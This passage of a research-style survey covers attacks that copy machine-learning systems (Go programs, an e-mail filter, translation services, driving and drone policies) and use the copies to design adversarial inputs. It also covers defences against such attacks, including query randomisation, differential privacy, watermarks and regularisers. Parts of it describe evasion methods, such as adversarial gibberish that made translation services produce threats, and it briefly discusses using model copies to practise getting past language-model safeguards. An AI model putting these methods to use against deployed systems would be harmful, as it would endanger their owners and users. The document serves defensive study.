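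Replacing the victim's gradients with the surrogate's reduced the mean damage from the simpler attack from 83.9% to 34.7%. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance ($p = 0.005$). For the full attack, the damage fell from 81.9% to 65.2%, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.24$). With only five segments on one side of the comparison, the trial was too small to distinguish a modest reduction from none. Keeping the policy's weights secret would have helped an owner a lot against the simpler attack but perhaps not much against the full one.

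Stealing the victim's cost critic, which estimates future safety violations, would have helped the attacker less than the recordings did. Fan and colleagues explain that the critic's estimate barely changed within the perturbation limit, and that following its gradient mainly made the car slow down.

### The nearest cases outside the laboratory

None of the sources discussed here documents a complete attack chain against a reinforcement learning controller in everyday use, such as one that drives a vehicle or manages a power grid. Such attacks may still happen, since an operator might mistake one for an ordinary malfunction or have reasons not to publicise it.

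Four other cases come close in different ways:

| Target | Trained by reinforcement learning? | Leak step | Attack step | Comparison without the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go programs | Yes | None, because the key program was public | Wins against several programs, one of them on a public server | Indirect |
| Proofpoint's e-mail filter | No | Researchers copied the filter | They got e-mails past the live filter | None |
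| Google, Bing and Systran translation | No | Researchers copied the services | They caused wrong translations on the live services | Yes, for Google |
| The language model Claude | In part | Its developer reports large-scale copying | None reported | Not applicable |

### Go programs and public weights

The best Go programs learn by playing against themselves and are far stronger than any human. Before each move, a program searches through possible continuations, and programmers measure the amount of search in "visits". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time.

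Wang and colleagues didn't need a leak, because KataGo's developers publish its network and earlier versions from its training. They let their attack run the network on any position and read its output, but not use its weights. Someone who obtained a working copy of a private program would have at least this much access, so the results show what could follow from such a leak.

Researchers trained an opponent that used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The opponent learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, which the opponent then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chances of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. It still lost to human amateurs, so it was beating KataGo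 by exploiting a flaw rather than by playing Go well.

Simple fixed strategies, such as playing random moves near the edge of the board, are the closest thing to a noise baseline, and none worked well once KataGo used even four visits. People had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw in ordinary play. This suggests that unlimited access to the network helped, though the comparison isn't controlled, since few of those players were probably looking for such a flaw.

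The same opponent won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It had never played them in training, and its search kept predicting KataGo's moves instead of theirs. Differences in how much the programs searched are unlikely to explain the lower win rates, because the opponent beat KataGo in 82% of games even when KataGo used a million visits, while Leela Zero used at most 40,000. Most of the opponent's success therefore depended on access to the particular program it was playing.

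A human carried the attack over much more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the opponent's games. He then won 14 of 15 games on a public Go server against the strongest program available there, a customised version of KataGo run by someone else. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's proprietary program FineArt. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Golaxy.

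The games on the public server are the closest of these cases to an attack chain against a deployed reinforcement learning system. The attacker found a weakness by studying one program, then used it against others without seeing inside them. But the attacker didn't need any secret information, and won by making legal moves. Keeping FineArt's network secret didn't protect it from a weakness it shared with a public program.

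Later versions of KataGo provide a rough test of whether out-of-date information still helps an attacker. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the attack. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the latest version at 32 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2025) continued training that opponent against a newer KataGo and raised its win rate from 0% to as much as 92%. Another of their opponents won 56% of games against a May 2024 version that used 65,536 visits.

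The information that Wang and colleagues collected lost most of its value when the victim changed, and new access restored much of that value. The later attackers also had more training, so access doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a stolen copy could become much less useful after the owner retrains the system, unless the attacker can get a new copy.

### A copied e-mail filter

The Proofpoint case is a complete attack chain against a commercial product. Researchers at the security company Silent Break Security first built a copy of Proofpoint's e-mail protection model, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces the case from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. They then used what they learned from the copy to write malicious e-mails that the live system scored favourably and failed to detect.

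The case is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a 2019 conference talk about it. PromptRiskDB classifies the case as an exercise, so it isn't evidence that criminals used the method.

The filter was a classifier that judged each e-mail separately, so each e-mail that got through was a success for the attacker, whereas a policy may recover from one wrong action. The case shows that someone can complete a chain against a live product, but it includes no success rate or comparison with e-mails written without the copy. Spammers have long got past filters by trial and error, so the copy may not have been essential.

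### Copied translation services and a proper control

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) included a control in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. They copied the English-to-German translation services of Google, Bing and Systran by collecting each service's translations of about 4.5 million sentences and training a network on them. They estimated that the data for a copy could cost as little as \$10. The copies scored within 0.6 points of the originals on a standard 0-to-100 measure of translation quality.

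They then used the copies to design inputs that the real services would mistranslate. In one attack, a small change to a sentence turned a chosen word in the translation into its opposite. Another attack used apparent gibberish that the service translated as a threat or an insult. Depending on the service and the attack, 11% to 23% of the inputs that worked against the copy also worked against the live service.

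To test whether the copying mattered, Wallace and colleagues trained a network of the same type without using Google's translations. It learned from the same collection of English sentences, paired with the German translations that came with the dataset. Inputs designed on this network fooled Google 8.8% of the time, which they describe as about half the rate for the copy. They don't specify which attack they used, but the description fits the gibberish attack, for which the copy's rate was 17.5%. The gain from the leak is then

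$$17.5\% - 8.8\% = 8.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The copy produced about 176 successful inputs to try on Google. If the control produced a similar number, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 2 to 16 points. The copy probably helped, but the benefit could be small or large.

This comparison is cleaner than most in reinforcement learning because the two attackers used the same type of network and the same English sentences, and only one had information from the victim. In Chen and colleagues' Pong test, the training algorithm also differed.

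In a laboratory test, Wallace and colleagues attacked a translation model they had trained themselves. Gibberish designed on a copy of the model fooled it 38% of the time. When two models were trained on separate halves of the data, gibberish designed on one fooled the other 11.5% of the time, which they call a very rough baseline. The gap of 26.5 percentage points is about three times the gap for Google, perhaps because this copy had the same architecture as the victim and learned from the same source sentences.

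They also found a phrase that disrupted Systran's translation of almost any sentence when added to the end. The disrupted translations scored 5.46 on the same 100-point scale, which here measured similarity to the original translation. By comparison, adding random word fragments of the same length left the score at around 60.

The results describe the services in April 2020, and Wallace and colleagues reported the flaws to all three companies. Applying the doubling to policies would be risky. A translation service returns a whole sentence for each query, which gives a copier much more information than the single action a policy returns. The attacker also supplies the input as an ordinary user would, without tampering with a sensor. Like the e-mail filter, the service handles each input separately.

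### Large-scale copying of a language model

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes copying on a larger scale. The company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its language model, Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the developers wanted to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools, and trained their own models on its answers. Anthropic acknowledges that this technique, called distillation, is widely used for legitimate purposes, such as when developers make smaller versions of their own models.

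The evidence comes from Anthropic, an interested party that competes with the accused developers and uses the report to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It says it traced the accounts through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners. Fortune (2026) treated the claim as an allegation and discussed where standard industry practice begins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) also attributed it to Anthropic. The alleged scale is at least plausible for copying some of a model's abilities, since Wallace and colleagues needed only 4.5 million sentences to imitate a translation service.

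Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used the copies to attack Claude. It describes the motive as building competing products, which doesn't require a copy as close to Claude as an attacker would want. A copy trained mostly on coding and reasoning might not share many of Claude's mistakes. Anthropic's main safety concern is that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. If so, they would be of little use for preparing an attack on those safeguards, because they wouldn't give the refusals that an attacker needs to practise getting past.

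## Experiments on defences

A system's owner can try to stop the leak, make the leaked information less useful, or make the system harder to attack. Researchers have tested all three kinds of defence, but mostly against attackers who don't adapt to them.

| Defence | What it should disrupt | What researchers tested | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting suspicious queries | The leak | An argument only | No test |
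| Random answers to unrealistic queries | The leak | Copying three simulated robots | No |
| Constrained randomisation | The leak | A proposal only | No test |
| Differential privacy | Leaks about single training records | The effect on performance | The guarantee covers every attacker |
| Watermarks | Disputes over ownership | Copying in CartPole | It didn't need to |
| Contaminated recordings | The usefulness of the leak | A full attack chain in three tasks | It retrained its models |
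| Adversarial training and regularisation | The attack | A full attack chain in three tasks | It retrained its models |
| Slower driving | The attack | A full attack chain in one task | It also tried the victim's gradients |

### Why ordinary-looking queries are hard to detect

A company that sells access to an image classifier can try to spot attackers by looking for customers whose queries differ from everyone else's. Chen and colleagues argue that this wouldn't stop their attack on policies, because their attacker runs the victim in its normal environment and only observes its actions. They didn't test a detector, but other attacks support their argument. For example, Behzadan and Hsu copied CartPole policies from 1,000 to 5,000 steps of ordinary play, which an onlooker could record without sending any queries.

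Chen and colleagues nevertheless list detection among three ideas for future defences, since imitation learning might leave a recognisable pattern across many queries. Both views can be right, because each query may look normal while all of them together look unusual, for instance if somebody restarts the same robot thousands of times. They also suggest training with a new, secret algorithm that the attacker's classifier can't recognise. The benefit would depend on how much a surrogate needs the victim's algorithm, and the evidence on that is mixed.

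Owners of classifiers can also limit what each answer reveals by making the model's confidence scores less precise or returning only the chosen class. A policy that returns only its action already has the strictest version of this defence, but Chen and colleagues still copied such policies.

### Misleading an attacker who doesn't know the input range

Odd queries are easier to find in Stealthy Imitation, Zhuang's attack on controllers whose environment the attacker has never seen, because the attacker has to guess which input values are realistic and many of the guesses are wrong. Zhuang's countermeasure checks each query against the smallest and largest values that the victim met in training. The victim answers normally if the query is within that range and otherwise returns an action drawn uniformly at random. Zhuang advises against ignoring out-of-range queries, because the attacker could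 then work out where the range ends.

The random answers mislead the attacker's search, which moves towards states where the victim is hardest to copy. No copy can learn to predict random actions, so the search now moves towards unrealistic states.

Zhuang tested this with 50 million queries per robot. The "distance" in the table is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the attacker's estimate of the victim's state distribution and the true distribution.

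| Simulated robot | Change in distance, no defence | Change in distance, with defence | Copy's share of the victim's return, no defence | Copy's share, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −83% | +6% | 98% | 0% |
| Walker2D | −83% | +7% | 101% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | −75% | +9% | 47% | 4% |

With the defence on, the attacker's estimate ended up slightly less accurate than when it started, and the copies were nearly useless. Zhuang says the defence does not impair normal use because valid queries still get correct answers. That may be too optimistic for a robot in the field, where a gust of wind could tilt it further than it ever tilted in training. The defence would then give a random action, which would be a terrible response. An owner could randomise only the answers to outside callers, but an owner who can tell those callers from the robot's own sensors could refuse to answer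 them at all.

The attacker in this test didn't know about the defence. Zhuang also discusses an attacker who knows about it and looks for randomness in the answers. The simplest way is to send the same query twice, because the undefended victims always give the same answer to the same query. To counter this, the owner could answer each out-of-range query as if it were a random or fixed point inside the range. Zhuang tested neither version, and both probably have a weakness. With a fixed point, every out-of-range query gets the same answer, which is easy to notice and copy, so the attacker's search might start working again. With a random point, a repeated query still gets different answers unless the owner computes the point from the query.

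The countermeasure also relies on the input range being secret. Zhuang found that ordinary imitation worked well even when the attacker drew queries from a rough approximation of the real states, with a separate bell curve for each input. Errors in the curves' centres harmed the imitation more than errors in their widths. An attacker who can look up typical sensor readings in a manual, or buy the same machine, may not need the search.

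Because Zhuang measured only returns, the results don't show how much the countermeasure would weaken an attack designed on a copy.

### Randomising only the harmless choices

A policy that acts partly at random is harder to copy, but it also performs worse. Behzadan and Hsu propose to limit the loss with constrained randomisation. In each state $s$, the policy finds its best action $a^*$ and every other action $a'$ that is almost as good:

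$$Q(s, a^*) - Q(s, a') < \Omega_{\max}$$

It then picks one of these actions at random. $\Omega_{\max}$ is the largest loss the owner will tolerate.

The printed algorithm has its inequality the wrong way round. It admits actions whose loss is at least $\Omega_{\max}$, while the text describes admitting actions whose loss stays below it. Suppose the limit is 1 point. When the CartPole pole is upright, the two pushes are worth 99.0 and 98.8 points, and when it is tipping they are worth 60 and 20. The rule in the text would choose at random while the pole is upright and make the better push when it tips. The printed rule would make the better push while the pole is upright, then choose at random when it is about to fall. An implementation based on the printed algorithm needs the inequality sign reversed.

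There is a second mismatch. The text limits the total loss, but the algorithm checks each step separately. If $Q$ holds the optimal values, the discounted loss over a whole episode can reach

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Omega_{\max} = \frac{\Omega_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 100 times the limit when $\gamma = 0.99$. To guarantee a total loss of no more than 5 points, the owner would have to set the limit at 0.05 per step, and few states may offer two actions that close in value.

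Behzadan and Hsu didn't test the method, and it may not protect the states an attacker most wants to understand. These are the states where a wrong action would badly hurt performance, and the policy still shows its true choice in them. The randomness might even help an attacker identify these states and time an attack, because an observer could guess that they are the ones where the victim acts consistently.

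Chen and colleagues also suggest adding randomness but don't test it. Their results give some reason to doubt that it would help, because a PPO policy already samples its actions at random, and their copy of one still closely matched its action probabilities.

### Differential privacy protects records, not the policy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any single record. Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025), in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, apply it to whole trajectories, each of which might hold one patient's treatment history. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ by one trajectory, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the training algorithm. For every set of policies $E$, the algorithm must satisfy

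$$P\big(\mathcal{M}(D) \in E\big) \le e^{b}\, P\big(\mathcal{M}(D') \in E\big) + \delta$$

Here $b$ is the privacy budget, usually written as $\epsilon$, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller $b$ means stronger protection.

The definition limits the accuracy of membership inference. If half the candidate trajectories are members and $\delta$ is negligible, a test on a single trajectory is right at most a fraction $e^b/(1+e^b)$ of the time, where $b$ is the budget. This limit is 52.5% for a budget of 0.1, 73% for a budget of 1 and 99.3% for a budget of 5. To rule out the 84% accuracy that Gomrokchi and colleagues reached on single Hopper trajectories, an owner would need a budget below about 1.66. The limit applies to every attacker, including one who knows exactly how the defence works.

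The guarantee is much weaker for groups. When two datasets differ by 50 trajectories, the effective privacy budget is 50 times larger, so 0.1 becomes 5 and the ceiling on attack accuracy rises to 99.3%. The guarantee would therefore barely limit Gomrokchi and colleagues' collective test, which judges 50 trajectories together. A patient who contributed many trajectories would have less protection for the same reason.

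Rio and colleagues obtain the guarantee by changing how the policy learns. If $\hat{g}$ is the gradient from a batch of trajectories and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\left(\min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \hat{g} \rVert}\right)\hat{g} + \xi\right)$$

The first term shrinks any gradient longer than $S$, which limits how far the data can move the policy. The second term, $\xi$, adds random noise in proportion to $S$ to hide the remaining influence. The algorithm uses each trajectory for one update and then discards it, so leakage doesn't build up over repeated use.

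Adding noise to the updates normally makes learning worse. Rio and colleagues report "limited impact" on performance for realistic privacy budgets, on deep reinforcement learning benchmarks where earlier private methods hadn't been tried. They describe most of the earlier work as theoretical and confined to small problems. Their result is encouraging, but the loss of return will depend on the task and the budget, so an owner has to measure it.

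Differential privacy doesn't prevent an attacker from copying a policy. It limits what the policy reveals about any one training trajectory, whereas the attacker wants to know how the policy acts. A handwritten CartPole rule such as "push towards the side the pole leans to" uses no training data, so it has a privacy budget of zero, yet anyone can copy it after watching a few episodes. Copying also doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because a copy made only from a private policy's behaviour reveals no more about the training records than the policy did.

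Differential privacy may help more against poisoning. If no single trajectory can change the trained policy much, an attacker who adds a few bad ones can't either. With a budget of 0.1, three additional trajectories can make any outcome at most $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ times as likely, again ignoring $\delta$. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on private training to certify policies against poisoned datasets. This defence works whether or not the poisoner has leaked information.

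An owner who wants to publish recordings could publish synthetic ones instead. *PrivORL* (2025) describes a way to generate synthetic datasets that protects either single steps or whole trajectories. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2026) also treats the whole trajectory as the unit to protect when a policy learns from recorded data. However, synthetic recordings are useful only if they show how to do the task. Since recordings of other safe policies were enough for Fan and colleagues' attack, useful synthetic ones might be enough too.

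### A watermark supports a claim of ownership

To watermark a policy, the owner trains it to respond in a secret way to a few states that never occur in normal use. If a suspicious product gives the same responses, the owner can argue that somebody copied the policy.

Chen and colleagues tested whether such a mark survives their attack. They invented five unusual CartPole states and assigned an action to each. During training, a correct response earned one point, and a wrong one ended the episode with a penalty of one point. They trained three marked policies with each of three algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO), then copied them. In the normal game, the copies scored as well as the originals. In the test for the mark, they behaved quite differently from the originals, whichever algorithm the owner had used.

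The attacker trained the copy on normal play, which never included the five secret states, so the copy never learned how to respond to them. The attacker therefore didn't have to find or remove the mark. A mark in states that do occur in normal play would be more likely to survive, but it would also change how the policy does its job.

The mark was somewhat unreliable even in the originals. The A2C and PPO policies sample their actions, so they sometimes gave a wrong response and scored lower than DQN in the test. An unrelated policy could also match the mark by accident, since the mark covers only five states with two actions each. If that policy's responses were effectively coin tosses, the chance of a match would be one in 32.

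A more durable watermark would help an owner prove a theft after someone publishes or sells the copy, but it wouldn't prevent a later attack. An attacker who uses the copy to design perturbations can keep it on a private computer, where nobody will test it for a watermark.

### Spoiling the recordings

An owner who must release recordings of an agent's behaviour can try to make them useless to a copier. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, train several policies that each do the task nearly perfectly but whose combined demonstrations mislead an observer. For example, if one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a copier who averages them may drive straight into it. Training improves the owner's policies while worsening the policy that an imagined observer would learn from them. Zhan and colleagues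 report finding such sets of policies, but the method could fail against an observer who sorts the demonstrations by policy and copies only one.

Fan and colleagues tried a simpler approach and, unlike Zhan and colleagues, tested it against a complete attack chain. They damaged the 20 recorded episodes in five ways: adding noise to the observations at one of two levels, adding noise to the actions, or replacing 25% or 50% of the episodes with those of a policy that acted at random. The attacker then trained its models on the damaged recordings and attacked the original victim.

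| Task | Safety cost of the attack, as a multiple of its value with clean recordings |
|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.71 to 1.25 |
| DroneCircle | 0.15 to 0.70 in 14 of 15 conditions |
| DroneRun | 0.16 to 25 |

Damaging the recordings protected the drone in DroneCircle, but it also made them much less useful to honest users. A policy trained on clean recordings earned 740 points, while policies trained on the damaged ones earned between −6 and 387.

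In DroneRun, the defence often helped the attacker. At the two smaller perturbation limits, the safety cost rose by a factor of 2.4 to 25. At a limit of 0.10, the attack had originally failed, with a cost of 65.6 compared with roughly 129 for random noise. An increase of at least 2.4 times brings that cost to 157 or more, so every type of damage made the attack more effective than noise.

Damaged recordings made the attacker's surrogate and its predictions of the next observation much less accurate, with errors up to about a hundred times larger. But in CarCircle, the recovered safety rule separated the two groups of states better than before, with its score rising from 0.75 to between 0.82 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect. An owner therefore can't assume that worse data leads to a weaker attack. The reason for the improvement is unclear, but perhaps odd recordings sometimes make the contrast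 with the attacker's own driving easier to learn.

The attacker in these tests also did not try to clean the recordings, though it could have discarded episodes in which the drone flew at random.

### Hardening the victim

A hardened policy is less sensitive to false observations, wherever the attacker got the information. Fan and colleagues attacked six hardened versions of their victims, which other researchers had trained using two general methods.

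Three had gone through adversarial training, in which the policy practises while somebody disturbs its observations. The disturbance was an attack that raises the reward, an attack that raises the safety cost, or uniform random noise. The other three used a regulariser, an additional term in the training loss that penalises the policy for changing its mind when the observation changes slightly. In general form, training minimises

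$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \eta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s + \eta)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss, KL measures how much the action probabilities change, and $\lambda$ sets how much the owner cares about stability. The table gives the mean safety cost per episode at a perturbation limit of 0.10, where the maximum is 300. The labels of the three regularisers are those that Fan and colleagues use.

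| Victim | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against reward-raising attacks | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained against cost-raising attacks | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regulariser "kl" | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regulariser "klmc" | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regulariser "klmr" | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded: return near zero without an attack |

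The regularisers reduced the safety cost in every task, and the best one cut it from 96.8 to 0.8 in CarCircle. When the attacker used the victim's own gradients, the safety cost was 7.5, compared with about 101 for the original victim, so the improvement wasn't only due to the surrogate's perturbations no longer transferring. This fits the theory of transfer, since a less sensitive victim is a harder target for every attacker.

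Adversarial training gave much less protection. It lowered the cost by about a third in CarCircle, made little difference in most of the DroneCircle tests, and raised the cost in DroneRun from 65.6 to between 108 and 259. The DroneRun victims may be no weaker than the original, whose cost was low because the attacker's surrogate for it was poor. The attacker's surrogates may have happened to resemble the adversarially trained victims more closely.

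Testing only with random noise would have made the adversarially trained cars in CarCircle seem nearly safe. Adversarial training reduced their cost under noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but under the real attack their cost was 65 to 72.

The regularisers' protection came with a large drop in performance. In DroneRun, the return without any attack fell by about half, from 1,137 to 553. Fan and colleagues left out the third regulariser because the drone received almost no reward with it. A drone that barely performs its task is less likely to break a speed limit, so some of the low safety costs may reflect overly cautious flying as well as stable decisions.

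Deliberate caution can protect an agent with a smaller loss of reward. In CarRun, cars trained by another method to drive more slowly earned 721 to 794 points instead of 853, a loss of 7% to 15%. At perturbation limits up to 0.10, they broke no rules, even when the attacker used the cars' own gradients. At 0.20, their safety cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car. A car well below the speed limit can take several wrong actions before it breaks the rule. The slower cars were trained with a different algorithm, so speed may not explain the whole improvement. The approach suits only tasks in which the safe margin is easy to define.

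Fan and colleagues tested only one trained policy for each combination of task and hardening method, and another training run might have given different results. The attacker retrained its models for each victim, which is a fair test of a determined outsider, but it didn't redesign the attack to get around the regulariser. It could also have used recordings of an unhardened policy, which produced a stronger attack than the victim's own recordings at every perturbation limit for three of nine adversarially trained victims.

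Retraining the Go program KataGo stopped the original attack but not the opponent that Tseng and colleagues trained further, which shows why redesign matters.

Schott and colleagues describe several other ways to harden a policy. In defensive distillation, a second network learns from the first network's action probabilities, which smooths its decisions. They note that attackers can still fool such networks, with or without using gradients. Recurrent networks, which use a sequence of observations, can reduce the effect of a single false one. Wu and colleagues object that adversarial training usually takes a lot of computing power.

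A safety shield replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, which may block an attack at the last moment. Schott and colleagues point out that the owner must be able to state the constraints in advance. The shield also needs a trustworthy observation, or the attacker can fool it along with the policy. In Fan and colleagues' MetaDrive experiment, the victim had a speed filter, but the attack still caused some speeding. They report no test without the filter, so the filter may have prevented much more speeding.

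### An order of checks for an owner

These results suggest reducing the policy's sensitivity to false observations before working on secrecy, because a hardened policy resists attackers whether or not they have leaked information.

1. Attack the system with its real weights, using the largest perturbation an attacker could plausibly apply. Record safety violations and early terminations as well as return, since MetaDrive's return hardly changed while the car was speeding. If little goes wrong, stealing the policy gives this kind of attacker little to work with.
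2. Repeat the attack with a surrogate trained from scratch and with recordings of other policies for the same task. If these attacks do nearly as much damage, hiding the policy won't help much, and the money is better spent on hardening.
3. Try a wider safety margin first, such as a lower speed, then a regulariser. After each change, measure the return without an attack and rerun the first two checks with newly trained surrogates. Passing a test with random noise isn't enough.
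4. If a copy of the policy clearly makes the attack worse, find out who can query or record the system. Restricting access is safer than adding random actions to a working controller. Random answers to unrealistic queries are worth considering for an interface that only outsiders use, as long as the real input range isn't public.
5. Before releasing recordings, run an attack built on the exact version to be released. If the owner has added noise to them, compare the result with clean recordings, because the noise may have made the attack stronger.
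6. If the training data describe people, choose a privacy budget for everything one person contributed, and measure what it costs in return. This check is necessary even if the policy passes all the others, because a policy that resists false observations can still reveal whose records it learned from.
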